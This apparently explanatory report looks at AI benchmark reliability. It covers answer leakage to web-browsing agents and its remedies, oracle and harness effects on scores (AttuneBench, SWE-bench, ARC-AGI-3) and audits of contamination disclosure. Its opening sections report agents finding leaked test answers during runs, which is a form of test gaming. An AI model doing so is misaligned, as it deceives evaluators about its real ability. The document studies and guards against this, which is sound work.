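A blocklist bars only the sites known to hold answers, so most of the web stays available. It can't cover copies that nobody has found yet, and Anthropic had to extend its list after the BrowseComp review. Blocking a whole site also removes its legitimate content. Han and colleagues recommend combining several filters with log review, since each will miss some leaks.

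Evaluators can also tell the model not to look for the answers. CAISI had not given models this instruction for Cybench, and has since made its rules clearer. Angulo and colleagues do not count such instructions as a control, because they work only if the model obeys them. CAISI also recommends checking the logs to enforce the rules.

Log review works with any type of test, but it finds leaks only after they have happened and requires complete logs. Commercial research agents often show only a summary and a list of the pages they visited. For those agents, Wang and colleagues had to compare the pages with the test questions and check the matches by hand.

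Publishing the logs lets outsiders look for leaks that the evaluator missed. SWE-bench publishes logs for the entries on its leaderboard, and users checked them to assess how much the leftover project history had affected the results. CAISI had been allowing internet access on SWE-bench Verified, and learned from other evaluators' logs that they did not. But published logs contain test questions and sometimes answers, so they can cause new leaks. CAISI suggests publishing logs for a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest private.

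### Rescoring after a leak

Once a review has found leaked answers, the evaluator has to decide what to do with them. The table shows how each option would affect two of the scores discussed above, BrowseComp with several agents and MedMCQA with web search:

| Treatment of leaked answers | BrowseComp (11 of 1,266 leaked) | MedMCQA (507 of 2,089 leaked) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them in | 86.8% | 87% |
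| Mark them wrong | 85.9% | 64% |
| Drop those questions | 86.7% | 85% |
| Block the leak and rerun | 86.6% | not tried |

The choice makes little difference when leaks are as rare as they were on BrowseComp. On MedMCQA, marking the leaked answers wrong would give the agent 64%, 8 points below its score without web access. That treatment discourages cheating, but the resulting score is no longer a useful estimate of ability.

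Dropping the leaked questions gives a more plausible score, but if those questions are harder than the rest, the remaining test is easier than the full one. Rerunning them with the leak blocked keeps the test the same and comes closest to the score the model would have got without the leak. Rerunning costs more, and the evaluator has to review the new logs in case the model finds another copy.

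## AttuneBench's comparison of its three evaluation modes

AttuneBench asks researchers to report the evaluation mode because the background information in Omniscient mode could make a model's score look better than it deserves. The paper also evaluates all 11 models in all three modes, so its results provide a test of whether the extra information raised scores.

### Why more information should help

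In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a person who makes the best use of what they know can never expect to do worse by looking at free information before deciding. Suppose a test asks whether each participant wanted advice, and 60% of them did. A predictor given only this figure should always answer yes, and will be right 60% of the time. If a profile then divides the participants into two equal groups, and 80% of the first group wanted advice but only 40% of the second, the predictor should answer yes for the first group and no for the second. It will be right 80% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second, or 70% overall.

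For the general case, let f(j, k) be the probability that the profile shows k, multiplied by the expected score for giving answer j when it does. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out Good's proof, which comes down to one inequality:

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

On the left, the predictor reads the profile and picks the best answer for each k, while on the right it has to give the same answer for every k. The left side can't be smaller, because a predictor that has read the profile can still give the same answer every time. The two sides are equal only if one answer is best whatever the profile shows. If 65% of the first group and 55% of the second had wanted advice, the best answer would be yes for both, and the profile would not improve the score.

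The theorem is about expected scores, so even an ideal predictor can do worse on a particular set of conversations if the people in it happen not to fit the general pattern.

Good also assumed that the predictor is certain to revise its probabilities exactly as the evidence warrants. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* shows that without this certainty, it can be rational to refuse free, true and relevant information. There is plenty of reason to doubt that a language model will revise its predictions correctly. In the 65% and 55% case, a model that overreacted to the small difference would answer no for the second group. It would be right 65% of the time in the first group and 45% in the second, or 55% overall, which is five points worse than without the profile. A model might make this mistake with a profile that reports symptoms of depression.

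Extra text can also change the form of a model's output so that the scoring program misreads it, and a model may use a long prompt less well than a short one. Pareto reports that accuracy fell from 86.6% in the first third of AttuneBench's conversations to 83.2% in the last third when judging what the chatbot's reply did. This is weak evidence that longer context hurts accuracy, since the later turns contain different replies and may be harder to judge.

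### How the extra information relates to the labels

The opening mood ratings in Omniscient mode are not scored labels, but they are closely related to the closing ratings, which are. Someone who starts out nervous will often finish at least a little nervous, so the opening ratings should help an ideal predictor. They might also help it guess which emotions the person tagged along the way.

The closing-mood prediction makes up 9% of the headline score. *AttuneBench* scores it from −1 to +1, after correcting for a model's tendency to rate too high or too low. An improvement of 0.1 therefore adds 0.9 points to the headline score. Almost half of the headline score comes from the turn-by-turn judgments and preferences, and a short personality questionnaire probably reveals little about whether someone wanted a follow-up question at turn four. Even an ideal predictor might gain only a few points,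 although oracle conditions that supply something closer to the answer have produced larger gains on other benchmarks.

The builders could measure part of this without running any model by submitting each participant's opening ratings as the predicted closing ratings and scoring them.

### No average gain

The 11 models' headline scores average 52.33 in both Default and Omniscient modes, and AttuneBench concludes that giving a model the profile does not systematically improve its performance. The average in Verbose mode is lower, at 51.45.

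The match between the first two averages is partly a coincidence. The published results for each measure, combined with the weights in the headline score, show roughly how many points each part contributed:

| Part of the headline score | Maximum | Default | Omniscient | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions at each turn | 24 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Judgments and preferences at each turn | 49 | 35.6 | 35.0 | 35.2 |
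| Predictions about the whole conversation | 27 | 12.0 | 12.3 | 11.8 |

In Omniscient mode, the models scored slightly higher on the two parts where knowing the opening mood should help, and slightly lower on the third. These changes are all well under a point and could easily be due to chance. If they are real, they are consistent with the extra information helping a little and something else lowering the turn-by-turn scores.

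Individual models' scores moved in both directions. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 1.1 points in Omniscient mode, while GPT-5.5 lost 0.9. AttuneBench's *Compare Models* also shows small gains for Claude Opus 4.6, from 54.3 to 55.0, and Claude Haiku 4.5, from 52.8 to 53.4. AttuneBench's *Analysis* uses a different scale for the modes, on which the models score between about 4.3 and 4.8. Six of the 11 models improved with the extra information, about as many as expected by chance, and the average change was almost zero.

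### Opus 4.7's mixed results

In Omniscient mode, Opus 4.7's results changed more than any other model's. Its accuracy at predicting which of two replies the participant preferred rose from 0.646 to 0.695, the highest figure for any model in any mode. Its predictions of participants' emotions also improved. But the score another language model gave its drafted replies fell from 0.833 to 0.506. No other model's draft score fell below 0.7.

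Some of the rise in preference accuracy probably came from the choice of conversations. Opus 4.6 rose by 2 points on the same 25 conversations, and the average over all models rose by 1. That leaves perhaps 3 or 4 points that could be due to the profile, chance, or both.

The builders think the draft-quality score fell because the format of Opus 4.7's output interacted badly with the grading model. The draft-quality score does not count toward the headline score, so on their account the fall would not matter much. They write in the appendix that Opus 4.7 "strictly improves" on measures based on agreement with the participants, and that only the draft-quality score drops.

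However, the yes/no questions are also scored against the participants' labels, and Opus 4.7's accuracy on them fell from 84.3% to 77.0% on what the reply did, and from 76.7% to 68.5% on what the participant would have wanted. The other ten models lost only about 2 points on each. A formatting fault could explain this too, if the scoring program failed to read some of the model's answers and counted them as wrong. In that case, Opus 4.7's headline score in Omniscient mode is too low. Without the extra losses on the yes/no questions, it would have been about 1.9 points higher, and the gain over Default mode about 3 points instead of 1.1.

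Alternatively, Opus 4.7 may have used the profile badly. A grader would be right to mark down drafts that told participants things about themselves they had not mentioned in the conversation. Reading the drafts would probably settle the question. AttuneBench also provides a script that regrades saved drafts with a different model, which would show whether the original grader caused the low scores.

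### Twenty-five conversations

The Default results cover 200 conversations, the Verbose results 50, and the Omniscient results only 25. The margin of error on an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so it is twice as wide in Verbose mode as in Default, and about 2.8 times as wide in Omniscient mode (√(200 ÷ 25)). AttuneBench warns readers of its leaderboard to keep the smaller samples in mind.

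The choice of conversations matters because some are much harder than others. When the builders divided the 200 conversations into an easier and a harder half, every model scored about 8 to 14 points higher on the easier half. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 11 points implies a standard deviation of about 7. The average over a random 25 of the 200 conversations would then differ from the average over all of them by a typical amount of:

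7 × √(1/25 − 1/200) ≈ 1.3 points

Even with no change of mode, the 95% margin is about 2.6 points in either direction, and the whole leaderboard spans only 4.2 points. If the 25 conversations were slightly harder than average, that could therefore have hidden a true gain of 2 points from the extra information.

The mix of participants could also produce an apparent gain. On the measure that gives partial credit for naming a similar emotion, the models' average rose from 0.259 in Default mode to 0.277 in Omniscient mode. In Default mode, this measure averages 0.310 for participants with no mental health diagnosis and 0.202 for those with one. A random sample of 25 conversations should include about 13 with participants who have no diagnosis. If it included 17, that alone would account for almost all of the rise.

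The profile was also tested on too few people. A participant's profile is the same in every conversation, so the 25 conversations contain at most 11 different profiles. Three participants supplied 128 of the 200 conversations, so a random sample of 25 would include about 16 of theirs. The result depends heavily on whether those three people's profiles happen to be informative, and adding more conversations with the same people would not solve this.

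### Comparing the same conversations

The builders could remove the differences in difficulty by comparing each conversation with itself. Suppose a model scores 45 on one conversation and 60 on another in Default mode, then 46 and 61 in Omniscient mode. An unpaired comparison sets two averages side by side, and the 15-point gap between the conversations makes a 1-point change look like noise. A paired comparison takes the difference for each conversation first, and finds a gain of 1 point both times. Its standard error is:

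standard deviation of the differences ÷ √n

The differences usually vary much less than the scores. Default mode covers all 200 conversations, so the builders already have the Default scores they need.

The appendix to *AttuneBench* uses unpaired comparisons. Its gain of 1.14 points for Opus 4.7, for example, is the average over 25 conversations minus the average over 200. The main text gives slightly different figures, which may come from paired comparisons:

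| Change from Default mode | Main text | Appendix averages |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, Omniscient: accuracy on preferred behavior | −0.074 | −0.082 |
| Opus 4.7, Omniscient: draft quality | 0.842 to 0.506 | 0.833 to 0.506 |
| Mistral Large, Verbose: headline score | −2.06 | −2.12 |

The best evidence is in the draft scores, where the final figure is the same in the main text and the appendix, but the starting figure is 0.842 in the main text and 0.833 in the appendix. This would make sense if 0.842 is Opus 4.7's Default score on the 25 conversations it was also tested on in Omniscient mode. The Mistral Large figure is less clear, because the main text labels it as a change in preference prediction, but its size matches the change in the headline score.

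The Mistral Large result has a p-value below 0.001. With a standard deviation of 7, an unpaired comparison would be unlikely to give such a low value for a 2-point change over 50 conversations, so the builders probably used a paired test here. The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.6 points or less, which means the paired differences have a standard deviation of at most about 4.4. If the differences in Omniscient mode vary by that much, a paired comparison over 25 conversations would have a margin of error of about 1.7 points for each model, so it could rule out a gain of 3 points but not a gain of 1.

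Running Omniscient mode on all 200 conversations would reduce that margin to about 0.6 points. Running the other 175 conversations would cost about $1,080 for all 11 models at the prices the builders paid.

### Verbose mode

Verbose mode gives the model no new information about the participant, so it would make no difference to an ideal predictor, though asking a real model to write out its reasoning can change its answers, sometimes for the worse. Ten of the 11 models scored lower in Verbose mode than in Default. A drop shared by almost every model suggests that the 50 conversations used for Verbose mode were harder than the full set, as with the new ImageNet photographs. But if the main text's figure for Mistral Large is a paired one, those conversations were only 0.06 points harder for that model, and the mode itself caused nearly all of its 2-point loss.

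Opus 4.7 was the exception, gaining 0.3 points in Verbose mode and overtaking Opus 4.6, 53.95 to 53.50. The builders suggest that writing out its reasoning helped Opus 4.7 predict preferences, but Opus 4.7 was already ahead of Opus 4.6 on that measure in Default mode. A lead of less than half a point over 50 conversations is weak evidence of a real difference between the two models.

### Why the mode still has to be reported

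The results do not show the inflation that the builders feared. The profile is unlikely to raise the average score of the 11 models by much, but a gain of a point or two would fit the data about as well as no gain. Even a gain that small would matter on a leaderboard where second, third and fourth place are within 0.1 points of each other.

Scores from different modes are not comparable even when the modes have the same average, so developers should report which mode they used. Opus 4.7 is third on the leaderboard with 53.6. If its developer published its Omniscient score of 54.8 without naming the mode, the model would appear to be first, ahead of Opus 4.6 with 54.3. But Opus 4.6 scores higher than Opus 4.7 when both run in Default mode or both run in Omniscient mode.

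A developer who could choose a mode freely would also have three chances at a good score. Two of the modes use small samples, in which lucky results are more common, so developers should report the number of conversations as well as the mode. The guideline calls only for the mode, which is enough as long as everyone runs the same 200, 50 or 25 conversations as the builders.

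## Other benchmarks that supply information a deployed system would lack

On AttuneBench, giving models a psychological profile of each participant made no clear difference to the average score. Extra information has helped more on some other benchmarks, where researchers have told a negotiator what the other side wants, shown a programming model which files to edit, explained a database's codes to a model writing queries, or picked out the relevant parts of a long chat history. These scores are a fair guide to a deployed system's performance only if the system would have the same help or could do as well without it.

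### Between the two scores

Suppose a model scores O in an oracle condition and D in the default mode, and the deployed system has the extra information in a share u of its uses. If real requests resemble the test items, then:

score in use = D + u × (O − D)

The oracle score, O, is too high by (1 − u) × (O − D), and the default score, D, is too low by u × (O − D).

The gap between the modes depends on how well the model copes without being told. Let r be the chance that it works out the information for itself, and M its score when it does not:

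O − D = (1 − r) × (O − M)

For example, a model might answer 80% of questions correctly when it has a piece of information (its oracle score) and 40% when it doesn't. If it can infer the information three times in four, its default score is 70%. If users supply the information half the time, the score in use is 75%, so the oracle score is 5 points too high and the default score 5 points too low. If users never supply it and the model can never infer it, the oracle score is 40 points too high.

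An oracle score badly overstates performance in deployment only when the information affects the results, the deployed system usually lacks it, and the model can't easily infer it.

The formulas simplify by treating a wrong guess as no worse than no information, although a model that confidently assumes the wrong thing may do worse. They also treat users as equally likely to supply the information for easy and hard requests, although users may explain more when a request is complicated.

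### Negotiators who know each other's secrets

In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) had language models act out 90 social situations, such as haggling over an antique chair. Each of the two characters has a private goal and a background that can include secrets. For instance, the seller asks $100 for the chair, and the buyer hopes to pay $80.

In the realistic mode, called Agents, each character has its own copy of the model, which sees only that character's goal and secrets. In Mindreaders mode, the copies still take turns, but each can also see the other character's goal and secrets. In Script mode, a single copy sees everything and writes the whole conversation at once. GPT-4 then rated how well the characters had achieved their goals, on a scale from 0 to 10. The averages cover 450 conversations per model and mode:

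| Model | Agents | Mindreaders | Script |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.95 | 7.45 | 8.44 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7.49 | 8.30 | 8.40 |

Script scores are higher than Agents scores by 1.49 points for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for Mixtral. But the two modes differ in more than information, because a model writing a script does not have to deal with an independent partner. Mindreaders mode differs from Agents mode only in information. By that comparison, information accounts for about a third of GPT-3.5's gap and nearly nine tenths of Mixtral's. When the researchers repeated the experiment with characters who had names but no background, the shares were 47% for GPT-3.5 and 61% for Mixtral.

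The results also depended on the task. In one task, two strangers at a party try to find out whether they have a friend in common. Mindreaders mode did about as well as Script mode, so knowing the other person's friends was almost enough to succeed. The shared friend's name came up an average of 13% of the way through conversations in Script mode, compared with 39% in Agents mode.

In bargaining, Mindreaders did significantly worse than Script. Script conversations ended in a deal 94% of the time, compared with 30% for Agents conversations. However, a single writer producing both characters' lines has little reason to let either walk away, so the 94% is weak evidence of negotiating skill.

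Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,252 Script conversations and tested it in Agents mode. Its average score rose from 6.95 to 7.93, and it reached a deal 93% of the time. They think the model learned to be agreeable rather than to negotiate. An oracle condition can therefore distort training data as well as scores.

A person who sends an AI agent to buy a chair can tell it the most they will pay, but not the lowest price the seller will accept, which the seller has good reason to hide. That information would help the agent and is hard to infer, so the omniscient scores overstate what the agent would achieve in use. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral are old models, though, and a current model might be better at guessing what the other side wants, which would narrow the gap.

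The researchers ask anyone who publishes a simulation to report its mode. For one well-known simulation from 2023, they had to read the code to find out which mode it used.

### Files taken from the reference fix

A seller's limit may never come up in the conversation, but the code that needs fixing is normally somewhere in the project and has to be found. The six projects in SWE-bench's development set average between 82 and 2,297 files each, and a typical fix edits two or three files.

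The experiments in *SWE-bench* (2023) put a selection of files in the model's prompt. In the ordinary setting, the selection came from BM25, a keyword search that ranks files by the words they share with the bug report. In the oracle setting, the prompt contained only the files that the reference fix had edited. Models did better with the oracle files. SWE-Llama 13B, which the benchmark's builders had trained for such tasks, solved only 3.97% of them even with the oracle files, so its gain was under four percentage points.

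Keyword search is a poor substitute for the oracle list. *SWE-Tester* (2026) reports results for BM25 keyword search on a related benchmark, in which models write tests that reproduce bugs. The top-ranked file covered 43.6% of the relevant files. The top 30 covered 87.7%, but only 3.4% of those files were relevant.

Combining several kinds of search has limited benefit. *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* (2026) tested rankings based on file paths, whole files, functions and short chunks of code on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. Even if someone who knew the answer picked the best ranking for each bug, the right file would come first only 54% of the time.

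By these figures, r is low for a system that relies on keyword search. It should be much higher for a coding agent that can open files, follow references and run the program. In February 2026, OpenAI cited a record of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, set by an agent of this kind without the list of files. The agent must usually have found the right files or remembered them from training. The list would therefore probably help such an agent less than the low figures for keyword search suggest.

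Benchmark builders still compare oracle and retrieval conditions. For each task, *SWE-Opt* (2026), a benchmark in which models make existing programs faster, stores the files that the developer changed. In the oracle condition, the harness loads those files directly. In the retrieval condition, BM25 searches the code as it stood before the change.

Users can sometimes point to the right file. *CodeGrep* (2026), which describes an agent that finds files for other coding agents, notes that bug reports often mention part of a file's path. A programmer who maintains the project may also know where to look. But the oracle list is more reliable than either because it comes from the fix itself. If an error appears in one file and the fix belongs in another, the list reveals part of the answer.

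### Hints about a database

Text-to-SQL systems turn a question in ordinary language into a database query, which often requires knowing how the database stores its data. For example, if a database marks cancelled orders with status code 3, a question about those orders is hard to answer without knowing the code.

*Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (2023) introduced BIRD, a text-to-SQL benchmark in which experts wrote a sentence of evidence for the questions that a deployed system would lack. The builders tested models with and without this evidence. They report that it clearly improved results at every level of difficulty, except that ChatGPT, when prompted to reason step by step, gained little from it or did worse. They suspect the evidence did not fit well with the model's own reasoning. BIRD's leaderboard marks the entries that used the evidence.

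Much of this evidence is available to a deployed system in another form. BIRD divides the evidence into numeric reasoning (how to calculate something), domain knowledge, synonyms, and explanations of the values in the database. *SEED* (2025) argues that a system can work out everything except the numeric reasoning from the database's structure, description files and sample values. A system that examines these first might get much of the benefit of the evidence without being given it. A score measured with the evidence would then overstate that system's performance only slightly, and the score of a model that neither receives the evidence nor examines the database would understate it.

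Calculations are harder to recover, because the database may not contain a company's own formula for something like customer loyalty. The company's past queries might contain it, and *BIRD-History* (2026) tests whether systems can use them. The paper also introduces a retriever that extracts fragments such as calculations and filter conditions from old queries. Adding it improved all four text-to-SQL systems tested. *Knowledge-to-SQL* (2024) instead describes a model trained on BIRD's expert evidence to write its own hints.

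Users are a less promising source. A user who knows the status codes could put them in the question, but someone who knows the database that well may not need help writing the query.

### The relevant conversations from a long history

*LongMemEval* (2024) tests whether a chat assistant can use what a person told it in earlier conversations. It has 500 questions, some of which depend on several conversations or on details that later changed. In the LongMemEval-S version, each question comes with about 115,000 tokens of history. The oracle version keeps only the conversations that contain the evidence.

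The oracle version adds no facts to the full history, but it selects the relevant conversations, which is most of a memory system's work. Users could seldom do this for the assistant, because someone who remembered exactly which conversations were relevant would often remember the answer too. A score on the oracle version measures how well a model reads the right conversations, and is little evidence of whether an assistant would find them.

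Researchers use both versions. *BudgetBench* (2026), a test of memory strategies under different limits on prompt length, used the oracle version and lists this as a limitation. *MemFlow* (2026), which describes a memory system for small models, used the oracle version because it marks the relevant conversations, which let the researchers report how many of them the system retrieved. That figure is probably higher than it would be in use, since there were no irrelevant conversations for the system to retrieve by mistake.

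*ENGRAM* (2025) describes another memory system and compares it on LongMemEval-S with a model that reads the entire history. That model is a better baseline for judging a product, because a deployed assistant could also read the entire history if it fit within the prompt limit.

Readers need to know which version produced a score. According to *Beyond Recall* (2026), published results for memory systems on LongMemEval range from about 68% to 85%, depending on the provider, the model and the version. A system could lead by a few points because it was tested on an easier version rather than because it has better memory.

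### One model with two harnesses

A model's score can also change a great deal without any extra information about the task. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 70.3% in another.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. At each step, the model sees a grid of colors and has to work out how the game behaves and how to win. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people playing for the first time.

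ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* covers two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep. The provider adapter also preserves the model's reasoning from one step to the next, and condenses long conversations so that the model can go on using its earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both scores for the original GPT-6 Astra, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives them for two later models:

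| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

These gaps are not oracle effects, because the adapter only lets the model keep what it has worked out for itself. According to ARC Prize, the standard harness already provides all the information needed to solve each game.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness, as examined in July, discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to figure out the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and summarizing the old history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

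OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, so the official harness understated the performance OpenAI's customers were getting. The company recommends that evaluators use the settings that real products use. It has an obvious interest in this, but the advice makes sense for anyone choosing a product. ARC Prize, however, uses its standard harness to compare all companies' models through the same simple interface. It also thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games through that interface. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result.

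The choice of harness can reverse a ranking. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 81.2% on the standard harness, almost 11 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra. In an ARC Prize table that gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, GPT-6.2 scores 100% and Fable 5.2 scores 97.72%, presumably with an adapter.

It can also exaggerate progress. The same table lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95%, a rise of 92 points in two months. But the GPT-5.6 score came from the official harness, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. If that harness did not change between the two tests, the rise on it was about 55 points.

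OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". That sentence does not mention the harness. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, ARC Prize published both scores on launch day, so readers could find the lower one.

Knowing which harness was used may not be enough to interpret a score. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on its reasoning effort setting. With the adapter, it ranged only from 96.7% to 99.9%.

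### Tools and extra attempts

ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote a route finder, then added code for combat and for predicting patrols. ARC Prize regards the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so their results and the model's are not directly comparable. But a score measured without such tools may understate how well the model would perform for someone using a coding agent, which has them.

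The number of attempts also matters. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a harness in which a model writes the rules of each game as a program and checks the program against what happens in the game. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% this way, and a pair of Claude models scored 98.98%. If a game's first result was below 80, the researchers reran the game with a stronger model or a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.

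Keeping the better of two results raises a model's average score even if the model doesn't improve between attempts. Suppose a model is equally likely to score 60 or 100 on a game. With one attempt, it averages 80. If it gets a second attempt after every 60, it ends up with 100 three times out of four, and its average rises to 90.

The rerun rule also relies on information that a deployed system would lack, since Zeng and colleagues used the benchmark's own scores to decide which games to repeat. A user would have to notice that an answer was bad before asking the model to try again. Reruns alone could hardly have raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13% to 95%, so most of the gain probably came from how the harness had the model work. The researchers state the rule, so readers can take it into account.

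### Assistants that already know the user

A default mode can give a model less information than it would have when deployed. An assistant with long-term memory may know that a user is going through a divorce and dislikes unrequested advice. In that case u is well above zero, and a test that provides no information about the user understates how well the assistant can respond.

This is a reasonable objection to making AttuneBench's Default mode the only basis for comparison. It does not make Omniscient mode realistic, because u differs between pieces of information. An assistant might learn something about a person's personality over months of conversations, but it would seldom have that day's mood ratings or the results of a depression questionnaire.

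A high score on LongMemEval would not show that an assistant can build such a profile, which requires working out from stated facts how a person thinks or what they would want in a new situation. *Beyond Recall* points out that every answer in that benchmark is a fact someone stated in the conversation.

Researchers could test a more realistic middle case with AttuneBench's existing data. A few participants supplied all the conversations, so a harness could give the model a person's earlier conversations, without the annotations, before testing it on a later one. If scores rose, that would mean Default mode understates what an assistant with memory can do. The result wouldn't apply to a user's first conversation or to people who turn memory off.

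### Using an oracle condition to find the weak component

Oracle conditions are useful even when their scores are unrealistic, because they help show which part of a system fails. A researcher replaces one component's output with the correct answer, leaves the rest unchanged, and measures how much the score rises.

Suppose a memory system finds the right conversation 70% of the time, answers correctly 90% of the time when it does, and never answers correctly when it doesn't. Its overall score is 63%. If the researcher supplies the right conversation, the score rises to 90%, so perfect retrieval would add 27 points. Perfect reading with the original retrieval would add only 7, so the developers should work on retrieval first.

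On SWE-bench, by contrast, SWE-Llama 13B failed on 96% of the tasks even when given the correct files, so better search could not have fixed those failures. *SWE-Tester* likewise concludes that editing the code, rather than locating it, is the main bottleneck when models try to reproduce bugs. Researchers who build booking assistants make a similar comparison on MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about hotels, trains and restaurants. They give the system either the true record of what the user has asked for or the system's own prediction of it, which separates errors in understanding the request from errors in answering it.

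The comparison works best when the oracle changes only one thing. Script mode in the social simulations changed two, and without Mindreaders mode, researchers could easily have attributed the whole gap to missing information. SWE-bench's oracle setting also changes two things, because it adds the right files and removes the irrelevant ones, and the removal alone might improve a model's score. To separate the two effects, a researcher could add any missing files to the BM25 selection and leave the irrelevant ones in.

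An oracle condition that makes no difference is harder to interpret. The information may be irrelevant, the model may already have inferred it, or the model may be unable to use it. AttuneBench's result for the profile is compatible with all three explanations.

A more informative experiment could give a model information closer to the answer, such as the emotions the participant had tagged so far. This would help the builders separate trouble reading feelings from trouble replying to them. They would compare only the model's drafted replies, since its emotion predictions would no longer be a fair test.

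## Surveys of what published scores disclose

To judge a score, a reader needs to know whether the model was trained on the test data, what it could access during the run, and which evaluation mode and harness produced the result. Several research teams have counted how often publishers disclose this information and found that they usually omit most of it.

### Five types of contamination

Angulo and colleagues classify contamination by which remedy fails against it. They reason that people who publish a score need to know which problems their precautions don't address.

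| Type | What reaches the model | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, in any wording | Keeping items and labels out of training data |
| Derivative | The document the item was written from | Tracking sources; writing items that combine several sources |
| Temporal | The later event that settled the answer | Using questions still unresolved when training ended |
| Distributional | Many other items with the same pattern | Changing names and numbers; generating new items |
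| Acquired | The answer, during the run | Cleaning and isolating the test environment; reviewing logs |

Each type of contamination can remain after the type above it is fixed. A private test set keeps the items out of training data, but the model may have read the case reports they were based on. Tracking sources does not help if the answer was published later. For example, a question may ask the model to identify the gene that causes a disease from evidence that predates the gene's discovery, but a model trained after the discovery can remember the answer. New questions avoid that problem but may follow a familiar template. Even if the template is new, the model may find the answer in a file during the test.

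Angulo and colleagues claim that a private test set prevents only the direct type of contamination. This is slightly too strong, because keeping the test private also stops an agent from finding a copy of it on the web. The agent can still find the answer in a source document or in a file that the evaluator forgot to delete.

Distributional contamination is the hardest type to distinguish from real learning, since people also learn mathematics by practicing on similar problems. The researchers suggest that before scoring, evaluators choose a set of harmless changes to the problems, such as new names and numbers, and then publish scores on both the original and changed versions. They treat a drop larger than chance would explain as evidence of contamination, but not as proof.

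### An audit of 41 documents

Angulo and colleagues then had two outside coders read 12 system cards (developers' reports on new models), 20 benchmark papers and 9 reports by third-party evaluators. In each document, the coders took the first capability score in the main text and looked for eight kinds of information about it. They marked each kind as fully reported, partly reported, absent or not applicable. The results cover 38 documents, because both coders excluded the other three:

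| Information about the score | Fully reported | At least mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores for groups of items | 39% | 58% |
| Elicitation budget | 13% | 92% |
| Direct contamination | 5% | 21% |
| Derivative contamination | 0% | 11% |
| Temporal contamination | 8% | 16% |
| Distributional contamination | 8% | 11% |
| Acquired contamination | 5% | 38% |
| Whether anyone can generate new items | 11% | 50% |

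The elicitation budget is the effort an evaluator allowed for getting the model's best performance. Five documents earned full credit, which required identifying the harness and giving at least two further details, such as its version or the number of attempts.

The row for acquired contamination covers only the 21 documents in which the model had access to something outside itself, such as a tool or a file. One precaution, such as restricted network access or a review of the logs, was enough for full credit, but only one document received it.

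No document addressed all five types of contamination. None gave a full account of the derivative type, so this would be true even if every document covered the other four.

None of the 12 system cards received full credit for anything, partly because of the audit's method. A system card covers dozens of tests, but the coders gave credit only for precautions that applied to the first one. Under this rule, Anthropic's corrections to its BrowseComp scores would earn no credit unless BrowseComp was the first benchmark in the document.

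### How far the coders agreed

The two coders often disagreed. The audit measures their agreement with kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The audit's version also counts near misses as partial agreement. Across the eight kinds of information, kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, with a median of 0.21. One coder later marked five documents again, and the two sets of marks had a kappa of 0.84.

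A low kappa can be misleading when coders give almost every document the same mark. If two coders each mark 90% of documents "absent" at random, they will agree on 82% by chance, so an observed agreement of 82% gives a kappa of zero. Similarly, the coders agreed on 79% of documents for derivative contamination, but kappa was zero.

The coders agreed on only 48% of documents when judging elicitation budgets, and rarity does not explain the disagreement. In eleven cases, one coder thought the document identified its harness and the other did not. A member of the research team classified all eleven as partly reported. If all eleven had counted as fully reported, the rate of full reporting would have been 42% instead of 13%, so the lower figure depends on a strict reading of what it means to identify a harness.

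The rate for acquired contamination is even less certain, and could be anywhere from 0% to 45% depending on how the disagreements are settled. In ten of the 18 disagreements, the coders differed on whether the question applied to the document.

The finding that no document addressed all five types is firmer, because no coder marked any document as addressing derivative contamination. But half of the 41 documents came from seven organizations, so the audit does not show how common each disclosure is across the field.

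### Overlap between training and test data

Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, checked whether 30 developers disclosed how much of the test data also appeared in the training data of their main models. Nine gave enough information. Four had open training data that anyone could search, and five had a published analysis or a description of how they removed test data before training. The other 21 published scores on public tests without adequate information about overlap.

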